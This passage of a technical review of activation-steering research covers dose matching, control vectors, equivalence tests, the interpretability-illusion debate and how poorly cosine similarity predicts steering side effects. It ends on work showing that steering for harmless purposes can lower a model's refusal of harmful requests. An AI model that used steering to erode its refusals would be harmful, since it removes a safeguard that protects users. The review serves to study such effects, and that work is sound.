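The direction detected capitulation better than chance in all three models, but ablating it clearly reduced flips only in Qwen2.5-7B, by about a quarter. Llama is the best example of a detectable direction whose removal makes little difference, because its interval excludes a reduction as large as Qwen2.5-7B's.

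Aamir and Bin Adil also say that ablation "moves nothing" in the smaller Qwen model. That claim is too strong, because the interval for that model extends to -5.9 points, so the effect could be as large as in the 7B model. The two Qwen intervals imply standard errors of about 2.0 and 1.8 points. The two changes differ by 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.7, so these data don't show that ablation worked better in one model than in the other. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that a higher AUROC predicts a larger causal effect, but this remains a hypothesis, given only three models and this much uncertainty.

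Details of the set-up can create or hide differences of this size. Running the model in lower-precision arithmetic changed the verdict on about one episode in ten. Llama produced repetitive text in 13% of episodes when run with the software needed for ablation, whether or not the ablation was applied. That doesn't bias the comparison, but the model was not behaving quite normally. Researchers therefore need to run both conditions with the same software and precision.

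### Matching the dose

One vector may have a larger effect only because it is longer. The simplest remedy is to scale both vectors to the same length before adding them to the activations. Activations differ in length between layers and models, so *How Far Can You Steer?* divides the length of the added vector by the average length of an unsteered activation. Adding a vector of length 10 to activations of average length 50 would give a relative dose of 10/50 = 0.2.

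In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured the size of each intervention as the normalised distance between the original and altered activations, because coefficients are not comparable across methods. This measure works for interventions other than addition too, such as editing the features of a sparse autoencoder. They also scored the coherence of the generated text, and found that steering often damaged it more than asking for the desired topic in the prompt did.

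Equal length doesn't mean equal disturbance, because a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Sadeghi and Becker dealt with this by matching the Kullback–Leibler divergence on unrelated text. For a small push of length c along a unit vector v, this divergence κ is about ½c²s², where s is the vector's capacity from the previous section. Solving for c and multiplying by v·g, where g is the effect gradient, gives the effect at a fixed divergence, a formula that Luo and colleagues also derive:

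effect ≈ √(2κ) × (v·g) / s

Matching by divergence therefore compares how much of the intended effect each vector produces for a given disturbance. The two kinds of matching can rank vectors differently, as these invented numbers show:

| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product with the effect gradient | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Capacity (s) | 2 | 1 |
| Effect when both pushes have length 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Push length that gives a divergence of 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
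| Effect when both divergences are 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Length is better for testing whether a push along v has the same effect as an equal push along u. Divergence is better for testing which vector changes the behaviour with less disturbance elsewhere. If the results differ, a paper should report both.

Luo and colleagues chose each coefficient without looking at the behavioural results, which prevents tuning it until the effects agree. They searched for a coefficient that produced a divergence between 0.09 and 0.11, measured over 16 tokens on neutral prompts. The match holds only for prompts like those and for that number of tokens. Some vectors can't be matched at all. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the search succeeded for 95% of random vectors overall but only 82% in Mistral.

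Testing two interventions at one matched dose is also not enough to compare their dose curves. Two vectors that both raise the probability of refusal to 0.99 at one strength may differ a great deal at half that strength.

### Controls

A control vector measures the effect of a comparable intervention that doesn't use the learned direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* compared mean differences with 20 control vectors of each of three kinds at 109 settings, each a combination of model, behaviour, layer and strength. The effect is the change in the probability of the intended answer when the model chooses between two answers. It averaged 0.124 for the mean differences.

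| Control | Average effect | Settings where the mean difference beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Mean difference with shuffled labels, equal length | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| Random vector with equal divergence on unrelated prompts | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

All three controls average almost zero, yet the mean difference beats the label-shuffled control much less often than the other two. Individual shuffled vectors can have effects that cancel in the average, because some point partly towards the real vector and others partly away from it. With only 20 vectors per control, the 97.5th percentile is close to the largest value, and the counts are rough.

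Luo and colleagues made each shuffled vector by taking the difference within each pair of contrasting examples, reversing its sign with probability one half, and averaging the results. Across 320 shuffled vectors, the cosines with the real vector had a standard deviation of 0.58, and a quarter of the cosines were above 0.5. For random vectors, the standard deviation was 0.014.

The shuffled vectors remain similar because the pair differences themselves largely lie along the real vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every pair difference has length 10 and a component of 6 along the real vector. Averaging n of them with random signs shrinks both the length and this component by a factor of about √n. The component is then typically about 0.6 of the length, so the cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.6, and using more pairs doesn't reduce it. In general it is close to

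A = rms(dᵢ·û) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, û is the unit vector along their average, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. For the vector that Luo and colleagues tested, A is 0.61, close to the 0.58 they measured.

This affects how to interpret a failure to beat the shuffled control. Four of the 320 shuffled vectors had a larger average effect than the real one, so the result (p = 0.016) missed the 0.01 significance threshold set in advance. But all four had cosines above 0.80 with the real vector, so they were nearly the same intervention. Luo and colleagues still count the result as a failure, because the test is valid if the signs really are interchangeable. They recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines alongside the test result.

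They also compared effects with cosines for all 960 of their control vectors, which they had matched for divergence. A third were random, a third were shuffled, and a third came from the eight directions along which activations vary most.

| Average cosine with the real vector | Effect, as a share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|
| -0.88 | -80% |
| -0.49 | -17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
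| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

In this one setting, cosine predicted effect very well, with a rank correlation of 0.94 among the shuffled vectors. But the effect was far from proportional to cosine, although the small-push formula predicts proportionality for a random mismatch. A vector with a cosine of 0.30 had 73% of the real vector's effect, and above 0.7 the effect hardly depended on cosine. So a vector can match the real one's average effect without being close to it in direction.

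Part of the explanation is that pushes at this dose are not small. Random vectors had 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average. A random vector and its opposite are equally likely, so a linear response would average to zero, and the positive average must come from the nonlinear part of the response. *How Far Can You Steer?*, which reports only a modest link between cosines and cross-effects, found almost no average effect from random vectors even at matched divergence. This is possibly because it averaged over steering towards and away from each behaviour, so the effect of a push that always raises the measure would cancel out. The table covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, and other settings may have quite different curves. It also pools three kinds of vector that differ in more than their cosines.

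### An equivalence test

A small or noisy experiment can miss a large difference, so the lack of a statistically significant difference is not evidence that two effects are equal. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the effects differ by at least some margin, and requires the data to rule this out.

The researcher first chooses the margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. They then steer with u and with v on the same prompts at matched doses, and subtract one effect from the other on each prompt. If the 90% confidence interval for the mean difference lies entirely within the margin, the average effects are equal for practical purposes. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

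In a hypothetical example, the measure is the probability of refusal, the margin is ±0.05, and the paired differences have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.30. With 200 prompts, the standard error is 0.30/√200, or about 0.021, and the 90% interval is 0.02 ± 1.645 × 0.021.

| Prompts | 90% interval | Significant difference at the 5% level? | Equal within ±0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | -0.015 to 0.055 | No | Not shown |
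| 400 | -0.005 to 0.045 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 0.013 to 0.027 | Yes | Yes |

With 200 prompts, the data show neither that the effects differ nor that they are equal. With 400 prompts and the same mean and standard deviation, the data show that they are equal. With 5,000, the difference is statistically significant but still too small to matter. Showing equality with these values takes at least 271 prompts, but a study should plan for more because its observed mean could be further from zero.

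The margin has to be small compared with the effect. If u changes the probability of refusal by 0.12, then with a margin of 0.05, v would count as equal even if it had only 60% of that effect. The margin should also be smaller than the gap between the effects of u and its controls, or a random vector could pass the test.

Luo and colleagues used a one-sided version of this test to check that their anti-sycophancy vector didn't lower the rate of correct answers by more than 0.10 when the user was right. In human ratings of free-form answers from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the rate rose by 0.03, with a lower confidence bound of -0.06 on the change, so the vector passed.

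The standard error formula assumes that prompts are independent. If 400 measurements come from 100 questions, each asked in four ways, the real uncertainty can be up to twice what the formula gives. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore computed their intervals by resampling whole questions.

Two interventions with equal average effects can also differ on most individual prompts. If the differences in the example follow a bell curve, only about 13% of prompts have a difference within ±0.05. Some of that spread may be random variation in the sampled text, which a researcher can estimate by steering with u twice, using fresh samples each time. To claim that two dose curves or sets of side effects are equal, a researcher can run the equivalence test on every dose and every side effect and require all the tests to pass. This requires more data but no correction for multiple tests, because a single failure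 blocks the claim.

### Splitting a vector into shared and remaining parts

If v is similar to u and has a similar effect, the overlap may not be the reason. To find out, a researcher can split v into the part along u and the remainder at right angles to it, and steer with each alone. If both are unit vectors and their cosine is 0.6, then

v = 0.6u + 0.8m

where m is a unit vector orthogonal to u. The shared part has length 0.6 and the remainder has length 0.8, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Suppose v raises the log-odds of refusal by 0.50. The table gives three possible results, all with invented numbers.

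| Effect of 0.6u alone | Effect of 0.8m alone | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.05 | v works mostly through its overlap with u |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | The overlap has little to do with v's effect |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | The parts have more effect together than separately |

For small pushes, the two effects add up to the effect of v, as in the first two rows. The third row can occur only when the response is not linear. Both parts should keep their original lengths, because rescaling them to length 1 would increase the first by 67% and the second by 25%. Random vectors of lengths 0.6 and 0.8 are suitable controls. The result also depends on the dose, so it helps to repeat the split at several doses.

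Splitting is less straightforward for ablation and swapping. There a direction determines both how much to change and which way to push. If v = a + b, the first-order effect of ablating v is

-(a·h + b·h)(a·g + b·g)

Multiplying this out gives four terms. Ablating a or b alone produces only (a·h)(a·g) or (b·h)(b·g). The cross terms (a·h)(b·g) and (b·h)(a·g) appear only when a and b are combined in v, so ablating v may work even if ablating either part alone does not.

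### Can an intervention work through a path the model doesn't use?

Makelov and colleagues show that a swap can succeed entirely through such a cross term. Their simplest example is a network that stores an input x as h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is 0 for every input, so x normally reaches the output through h₃.

Swapping the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the input 5 into the input 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. Swapping h₃ would also change the output to 5, but this swap leaves h₃ unchanged. It reads the difference between the inputs from h₁, which doesn't affect the output, and writes it into h₂, which normally carries no information.

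The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a text that says Mary and John went shopping and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues used optimisation to find two directions that represent which name came first, one inside a layer's MLP and one in the residual stream after that layer. They swapped the activations along each direction between sentences with the names in different orders. The table shows the resulting percentage fall in the model's log-odds preference for the correct name. A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

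| What they swapped | Inside the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that later computation ignores | 0% | 13.9% |
| The entire activation | -8% | 123.6% |

The direction inside the MLP has a sizeable effect, but removing its ignored part eliminates most of that effect. Swapping the entire MLP activation, which includes that direction, doesn't help, so the MLP probably doesn't normally pass on the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all its effect after they remove its ignored part, which they defined here as whatever three attention heads known to matter for this task don't respond to.

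Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the splitting test can also reject a direction that the network uses. In the small network, they split h₃'s direction (0, 0, 1) into (0, -0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Swapping along the second part alone keeps only 20% of the effect.

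That figure depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap with a unit vector, and rescaling the part to length 1 restores the full effect. But the readable part of the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also has the full effect at length 1, and it keeps 40% of that effect at its reduced length. So the test can't separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output weights read hundreds of dimensions instead of one.

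Wu and colleagues also dispute the GPT-2 result. Swapping the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while they often see success rates around 85% in their own work. They interpret the low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that judging a component by how often it changes the answer is too strict, because several components usually share a task, and one that shifts half of the log-odds matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

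The larger disagreement is about whether to use the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues point out that natural activations vary along directions that later layers ignore, so mixed directions like these will be common, and they regard these directions as facts about the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their small network depend on the choice of coordinates, since rotating h can make the suspicious direction the normal path. But they reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

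Both sides accept that the swap changes the output. Changes in output are enough to show that two interventions have the same effect, but not that the model normally uses both directions in the same way. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer for the second claim, because all information at a token position passes through it and none can bypass the swap. This reasoning applies less well to activation addition, which can push directly along a direction that is normally inactive. *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested four steering methods on 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT. Gradient training produced the vectors with the largest behavioural effects, and these were nearly orthogonal to the sparse-autoencoder features for the same concepts. Those features may be incomplete, but the result is a reason not to infer what a model represents from how well a vector steers it.

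Makelov and colleagues therefore also examined their residual-stream direction in the unmodified model. Activations along it clearly separated the two name orders, and the attention heads known to supply this information wrote to it. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which the later heads' choice of name is most sensitive.

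## Testing the prediction across many pairs of behaviours

People often use the cosine between two steering vectors to guess whether steering one behaviour will change the other. A single pair of behaviours could fit or contradict that guess by chance, so a test needs many pairs. Researchers steer each behaviour in turn, measure all the others, and put the results in a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. The entries off the diagonal are the cross-effects. Researchers then test how well the cosines between the steering vectors predict these cross-effects. With seven behaviours there are 42 cross-effects but only 21 different cosines, because each pair has one cosine and two cross-effects, one from steering each behaviour.

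### How one entry of the table is computed

Ong and colleagues built these tables for 67 behaviours in three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours include using analogies, explaining code clearly and declining borderline requests. Each steering vector is a mean difference from about 50 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt expresses the behaviour and the other suppresses it. For each model, they took all the vectors from one layer just before the middle and steered at that same layer.

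Steering with some vectors didn't reliably change the matching behaviour in the intended direction, so the table has no rows for those behaviours. This left 52 rows for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. The excluded behaviours still have columns, since a vector for another behaviour might still change them.

A behaviour can change only on prompts where it could appear, so the authors used 96 prompts from six sets, including coding questions, messages from upset customers and borderline-harmful requests. For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent. They generated four replies to each prompt at each of five evenly spaced strengths in that range. A separate language model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

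For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the ratings s at the different strengths α. Its slope is

Σ(α - ᾱ)s / Σ(α - ᾱ)²

where ᾱ is the average strength. The entry in the table is the average slope over all the prompts. Multiplying it by the width of the range gives the total change in the rating. For example, if strengths of -0.04, -0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.04 produce average ratings of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4, the slope is 5. The range is 0.08 wide, so the total change is 0.4 points. Real responses curved a little, but within these ranges a straight line lost little information.

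Side effects were common. Between 33% and 50% of the cross-effects were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, or 22 to 33 for each steering vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In Gemma-3-4B, the largest effect came from steering towards clear explanations of policy, which raised the rating for initiative by 1.09 points. In a small control experiment, random directions moved the ratings by about 0.007 points. Tables computed from separate halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, so most of the pattern is reproducible.

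The ratings are less certain. A second judge model ranked replies much as the first did (correlation 0.93). But when one author checked 15 behaviours by rating replies, starting from a language model's draft ratings, agreement with the judge reached the target of 0.70 on only four. The tables are therefore good evidence of how a language model rates the replies, but weaker evidence of how a person would.

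One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each table. In this pattern, some vectors make replies more elaborate, which raises the ratings for initiative and giving examples and lowers those for punchiness and minimal answers, while other vectors do the reverse. Reply length explains at most 19% of the cross-effects, so the judge was not simply rating long answers higher.

### Cross-effects that point in opposite directions

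In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two cross-effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours where both were significant, depending on the model. Few of these opposite signs were due to chance. All 39 of these pairs in Gemma-3-4B passed a stricter test that required both effects to be significant in their observed directions, as did 89 of 90 in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

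The small-push formula from an earlier section shows how this can happen. Suppose behaviours A and B have steering vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with cosine 0.6, and effect gradients (1, -1) and (1, 1). Each vector then raises its own behaviour, by 1 for A and 1.4 for B per unit of push. Steering with A's vector also raises B by 1, but steering with B's vector changes A by 0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2. The two cross-effects can differ in size and sign because they use different vectors and different gradients.

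Any symmetric measure, including cosine, gives each pair of behaviours a single value, so when the two cross-effects have opposite signs, it must predict the wrong sign for one of them. If 18% to 26% of pairs have opposite signs, even the best possible symmetric measure gets 9% to 13% of the signs wrong.

A symmetric measure can at best predict the average of the two cross-effects in each pair. Ong and colleagues calculate that the differences between the two make up 35% to 41% of the total squared size of the effects, so a perfect symmetric measure could account for roughly 60% of that total. This figure is approximate because the calculation includes noise and each vector's effect on its own behaviour. Cosine does much worse than that, so asymmetry can explain only part of its failure.

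The elaboration pattern can't explain the opposite signs either, so they must come from the rest of the table. Suppose every effect were a × b, where a is how much the vector makes replies more elaborate and b is how much the behaviour's rating responds to elaboration. For behaviours A and B, the product of the two cross-effects would be a_A b_B × a_B b_A. This equals a_A b_A × a_B b_B, the product of the two vectors' effects on their own behaviours. Those effects are both positive for vectors that work, so the cross-effects would have the same sign.

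### How much the cosines explain

Ong and colleagues tested how well cosine predicts cross-effects by leaving out one behaviour at a time. They fitted a straight line relating cosines to cross-effects for all pairs that didn't include that behaviour, then used the line to predict the cross-effects in that behaviour's row and column. The table shows how much of the variance in the cross-effects the predictions explained.

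| Model | Ordinary cosine | Ordinary cosine, shared component removed | Whitened cosine, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.1% | 5.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.9% | 23.1% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4% | 2.9% | 17% |

Ordinary cosine similarity explains at most 19% of the variance in cross-effects, and the best variant explains 23%. The smallest share the test could reliably detect is about 4%. Each model has at least one value well above that, so the cosines contain some information about cross-effects, but they leave more than three quarters of the variance unexplained.

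The middle column shows the results after subtracting the direction that the steering vectors most have in common. This subtraction raises the figure from about 1% to 23% in Gemma-3-12B but nearly eliminates it in Qwen. A researcher with a new model would not know in advance which result to expect. The authors make the same point about choosing between ordinary and whitened cosine, since they could tell which was better only after measuring the cross-effects. But whitened cosine would have been a reasonable choice in all three models, as it does nearly as well as ordinary cosine in Qwen and much better in the other two.

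Cosine had no predictive value in a smaller experiment with 26 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, where each vector came from a layer chosen for its own behaviour. Comparing vectors across layers may be part of the reason, although translating them all to a common layer first didn't help. The experiment also used fewer prompts and did not adjust the strength for each vector, so the choice of layers may not be the cause.

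### Forecasting with a propagation map

A cosine treats the two behaviours in the same way, although one is steered and the other is only measured. Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that represents them differently, with a steering vector for the first and a probe for the second. It takes four steps:

1. Run the model without steering on ordinary prompts. For each reply, record the activation at the steering layer, the activation four or five layers later, and the judge's ratings. They used 1,288 to 2,039 replies for each model.
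2. For each behaviour, fit a probe r that predicts its rating from the later activation.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. This is the propagation map.
4. For a steering vector v, calculate Wv, which estimates how the push will look at the later layer. The forecast is the dot product of Wv and r.

For example, suppose v is (1, 0) and r is (-1, 1). Their dot product is -1, so comparing them directly predicts that steering lowers the rating. If the map for the intervening layers keeps the first entry and adds twice its value to the second, then Wv is (1, 2) and the forecast is -1 + 2 = 1, which has the opposite sign.

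The forecast, (Wv)·r, equals v·(Wᵀr), so it has the same form as the small-push formula v·g, with Wᵀr as an estimate of the effect gradient g. The estimate comes entirely from unsteered text, so it can be wrong if steering pushes activations somewhere that ordinary text does not. Unlike cosine, the forecast is asymmetric, because swapping the two behaviours changes both the vector and the probe.

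The method had to rank the effects of a new steering vector on many behaviours, and the effects of many vectors on a newly measured behaviour. These forecasts were scored by their rank correlation with the measured cross-effects. Only behaviours that a probe could detect reasonably well were included, which left 37 to 46 of the 67.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B, new vector | Gemma-3-4B, new behaviour | Gemma-3-12B, new vector | Gemma-3-12B, new behaviour | Qwen2.5-7B, new vector | Qwen2.5-7B, new behaviour |
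|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Propagation map | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Reliability ceiling | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The reliability ceiling is the correlation that a perfect forecast would have with these noisy measurements. The map predicts better than ordinary cosine in all six columns, and the difference is significant in five. Its advantage over whitened cosine is smaller, and the two do equally well for new behaviours in both Gemma models. Even the map is far below the ceiling, so it misses most of what a better forecast could predict.

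The map's advantage over ordinary cosine also depends on the task, and is unproven for guessing the sign of a cross-effect when the cosine is large. Among the tenth of cases where the map predicted the largest effects, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine got 66% to 75% right on its own strongest predictions. In a matched comparison, the map led by 1 to 4 percentage points, too small a difference to distinguish from zero. The map still has a practical benefit, because it needs only a probe for the measured behaviour and so works for behaviours that have no working steering vector.

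Most of the map's error seems to come from the probes. When the authors replaced the predicted push with the actual change in activations after steering, the correlations stayed between 0.27 and 0.45. They then refitted the probes to measured cross-effects instead of unsteered text, and the correlation for new vectors rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. This agrees with the earlier finding that the best detector of a concept is often a poor guide to what will change it. But refitting requires steering experiments, so it can't predict effects before any steering is done.

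### Why the size of an effect depends on the measured behaviour

None of these methods is good at finding the largest side effects. In Ong and colleagues' tables, which behaviour is measured alone explains 34% to 49% of the variance in the absolute size of the effects, while which behaviour is steered alone explains 5% to 15%. Some behaviours change easily under almost any steering vector, and others hardly change at all.

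They tested how well different methods could identify the largest tenth of a new vector's effects. When they ranked behaviours by their average response to all the other vectors, 42% to 54% of the top five were in that tenth, compared with 25% to 34% when they used the propagation map. For a researcher who has already steered a model with several vectors, those results are therefore a better guide to the size of future side effects than comparing directions.

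The small-push formula gives a likely reason. A behaviour with a long effect gradient responds strongly to many different vectors, and the cosine between two steering vectors contains no information about that length.

### Seven behaviours at seven depths

*How Far Can You Steer?* tests the same idea with a different design, using seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy, hallucination and a preference for immediate reward, in four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The author steered with each behaviour's mean difference at seven depths in each model, using pushes 20% as long as a typical activation at that layer. Measuring the other six behaviours each time gave 42 cross-effects per depth in each model, or 1,176 in total. Each effect is the change in the average probability of the answer that matches the measured behaviour.

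The rank correlation between cosines and cross-effects was 0.29, with a range of 0.21 to 0.37 across the four models. The correlation between their absolute values was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Most of the gap between 0.29 and 0.04 comes from ignoring the signs. If cosines and effects both followed bell curves centred on zero, a rank correlation of 0.29 between the signed values would imply one of only about 0.06 between their sizes. At this level of correlation, a large cosine is little evidence of a large effect. Under the same assumption, cosine would predict the sign of the effect correctly only about 60% of the time.

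Many of the effects were also tiny. The average size of the change in probability was 0.036 at the most responsive depth, about 42% of the way through the model, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. Noise in measuring effects this small would lower both correlations, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger.

The 1,176 measurements are not independent. Each vector contributes to many cross-effects, so one unusual vector can affect a large part of the result, and the same seven behaviours appear in every model and at every depth. Treating the measurements as independent would give the correlation a standard error of about 0.03, which would put 0.29 ten standard errors from zero and overstate the evidence.

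The paper deals with this by shuffling the names of the behaviours rather than the individual measurements. It reassigns the seven names in the same way across all models and depths, then recalculates the correlation. The names can be assigned in 7! = 5,040 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/5,040, or about 0.0002. The paper reports this value, which means that no other assignment gave a correlation as high as the true one. The relationship is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but seven behaviours are too few to show that it holds for behaviours in general.

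The same problem is worse in a larger table. With 52 steering vectors, each vector contributes to 51 effects in its row and 51 in its column. Ong and colleagues left out one whole behaviour at a time, so that a method could not use some of a vector's effects to predict the rest.

### Vectors for the same concept or purpose

Two other studies compare vectors that are meant to have the same effect. If cosine similarity predicts anything, it should predict whether one of these vectors can replace another.

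Zeng and colleagues tested their text and image vectors in three models, measuring how well a vector from one medium steered the other as a share of how well that medium's own vector did. Across 63 combinations of concept, model and range of layers, the rank correlation between this share and the cosine similarity of the two vectors was 0.38. The Pearson correlation was 0.22, which would not be significant at the 5% level even if all 63 points were independent. The points are not independent, because each concept appears up to nine times.

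The relationship also varied a lot between models. In UniAR, the rank correlation was 0.76 for text vectors that steered images. In Emu3.5, nearly all the cosines were close to zero, but text vectors still steered images slightly better on average than the native vectors. The authors think this is mostly because Emu3.5's image vectors were weak. A weak native vector makes the share large and unreliable, so the correlation partly depends on how well the native vectors work.

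Again, the same cosine corresponds to two different effects. Averaged over models and layers, text vectors for object size were 112% as successful as the native vectors at steering images, while image vectors for size were only 32% as successful as the native vectors at steering text.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how well their vectors for mentioning a hint worked. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors from three question sets and from all three combined had pairwise cosines of 0.30 to 0.64. But steering with them had almost no effect on two of the sets and raised the rate of mentioning the hint by only about 5 percentage points on the third. Vectors can be similar because they share something other than the intended effect, and we can't tell from their cosine whether either one works.

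In Gemma-3 12B, a vector from one question set had a cosine of only 0.04 with the vector from another set, MMLU, but still increased mentions of the hint on MMLU. The two vectors came from layers 3 and 10, so their cosine is hard to interpret. The paper also reports that directly optimised vectors were nearly orthogonal to mean differences and had similar effects. This evidence is weak because the cosines come from a setting in which the mean difference's effect was 6 percentage points, with a 90% interval of plus or minus 9, so the effects could look similar because both vectors do little.

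That study showed most clearly that the choice of test questions mattered more than the origin of the vector. When vectors were moved between question sets, their effects had a correlation of 0.97 with the effects of the new set's own vectors, and only 0.22 with their effects on the original set. For vectors moved between different types of hint, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.11. The high values are partly an artefact of measuring both effects against the same unsteered replies. Measuring the two effects on separate halves of the questions lowered them to 0.75 and 0.41, and noise in the smaller samples could account for the remaining gap from 1. Ong and colleagues similarly found that, across behaviours, the size of an effect depended mostly on what they measured.

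### How pooling can create a trend

Including vectors that don't work can do more than weaken a correlation. A blog post by Nadaf gives an example, but it is a weak source. Moderators of the discussion forum LessWrong rejected it under their rules against text written with a language model and for falling short of their standard for new users. Its numbers are useful here only to illustrate a statistical error.

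Nadaf built vectors to make Llama-3.1-8B perform three tasks: giving the opposite of a word, capitalising a word and reversing the sentiment of a phrase. For each task, he built one vector from each of eight prompt templates, then tested whether a vector from one template worked on another. Across 2,688 combinations, the correlation between the cosine similarity of the two templates' vectors and success was -0.57. This would suggest that more similar vectors are worse substitutes for each other, which is hard to believe.

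| Task | Success with the original template | Correlation between cosine and success on other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 57% | -0.15 |
| Capitalising | 0% | -0.10 |
| Reversing sentiment | 2% | 0.25 |
| All three together | | -0.57 |

No single task has a strong negative correlation. The vectors for capitalising and for reversing sentiment almost never worked, but they tended to have high cosines with each other within each task. The vectors for opposites often worked and had lower cosines. Pooling the tasks therefore produces a negative correlation. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. He attributes the high cosines to the failed vectors mainly containing features of the prompts' wording and format.

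To avoid this error, researchers can first test each vector on its own behaviour and remove those that fail, as Ong and colleagues did for the rows of their tables. They should base removal only on that test, because removing vectors whose cross-effects look odd would bias the comparison with cosine. They should also calculate the correlation separately within each task and model. *How Far Can You Steer?* does this by averaging 28 correlations, one for each combination of model and depth. The correlation of 0.38 in the study of text and image vectors was calculated across three models with very different cosines, so this error is more likely to affect it. That study did leave out the left-right concept, which the researchers could not steer in most settings.

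### Why the figures differ

The figures look inconsistent partly because they are on different scales and answer different questions.

| Study | Vectors compared | Effect | Result for ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues | 47 to 52 behaviours at one layer per model | Change in a judge's rating | Explains 1% to 19% of variance; rank correlations of 0.14 to 0.28 |
| *How Far Can You Steer?* | 7 behaviours at seven depths | Change in the probability of an answer | Rank correlation of 0.29, or 0.04 ignoring signs |
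| Zeng and colleagues | Text and image vectors for one concept | Success relative to the native vector | Rank correlation of 0.38 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Vectors for one purpose from different data | Change in how often the model mentions a hint | Cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with little or no effect |

Squaring the correlation of 0.29 makes it comparable with a share of variance and gives about 8%, which is within the range of 1% to 19%. The two studies of cross-effects therefore roughly agree, despite using different behaviours, measures and ways of setting the dose. Ong and colleagues cite Bas and Novak's *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) for a similar finding, that the similarity of vectors alone is a poor predictor of steering outcomes.

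These results are much weaker than the rank correlation of 0.94 that Luo and colleagues found for many vectors and a single behaviour (see the previous section). In their experiment, the effect gradient was the same for every vector, and the cosines ranged from strongly negative to nearly 1. In a table of cross-effects, each measured behaviour has its own gradient, and the cosine uses that behaviour's steering vector in place of the gradient. The steering vector is often a poor substitute, because even one that steers its own behaviour well can have a low cosine with the gradient.

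### Does overlap with the refusal direction warn of lost safety behaviour?

Steering for a harmless purpose can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Ong and colleagues cite several papers that report this, including *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2025) and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li and colleagues, 2026). They also cite these two papers as disagreeing about whether overlap with safety directions can predict the effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* cites Li and colleagues for a connection between geometry and overlap among safety-related representations.

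The disagreement matters because people often check a new vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction as a precaution. For this check to give a useful warning, vectors with higher cosines should raise refusal more, and vectors with negative cosines should lower it.

Ong and colleagues tested this by comparing each vector's cosine with refusal to its measured effect on refusal ratings.

| Model | Steering vectors | Correlation | 95% interval |
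|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 51 | -0.22 | -0.47 to 0.06 |
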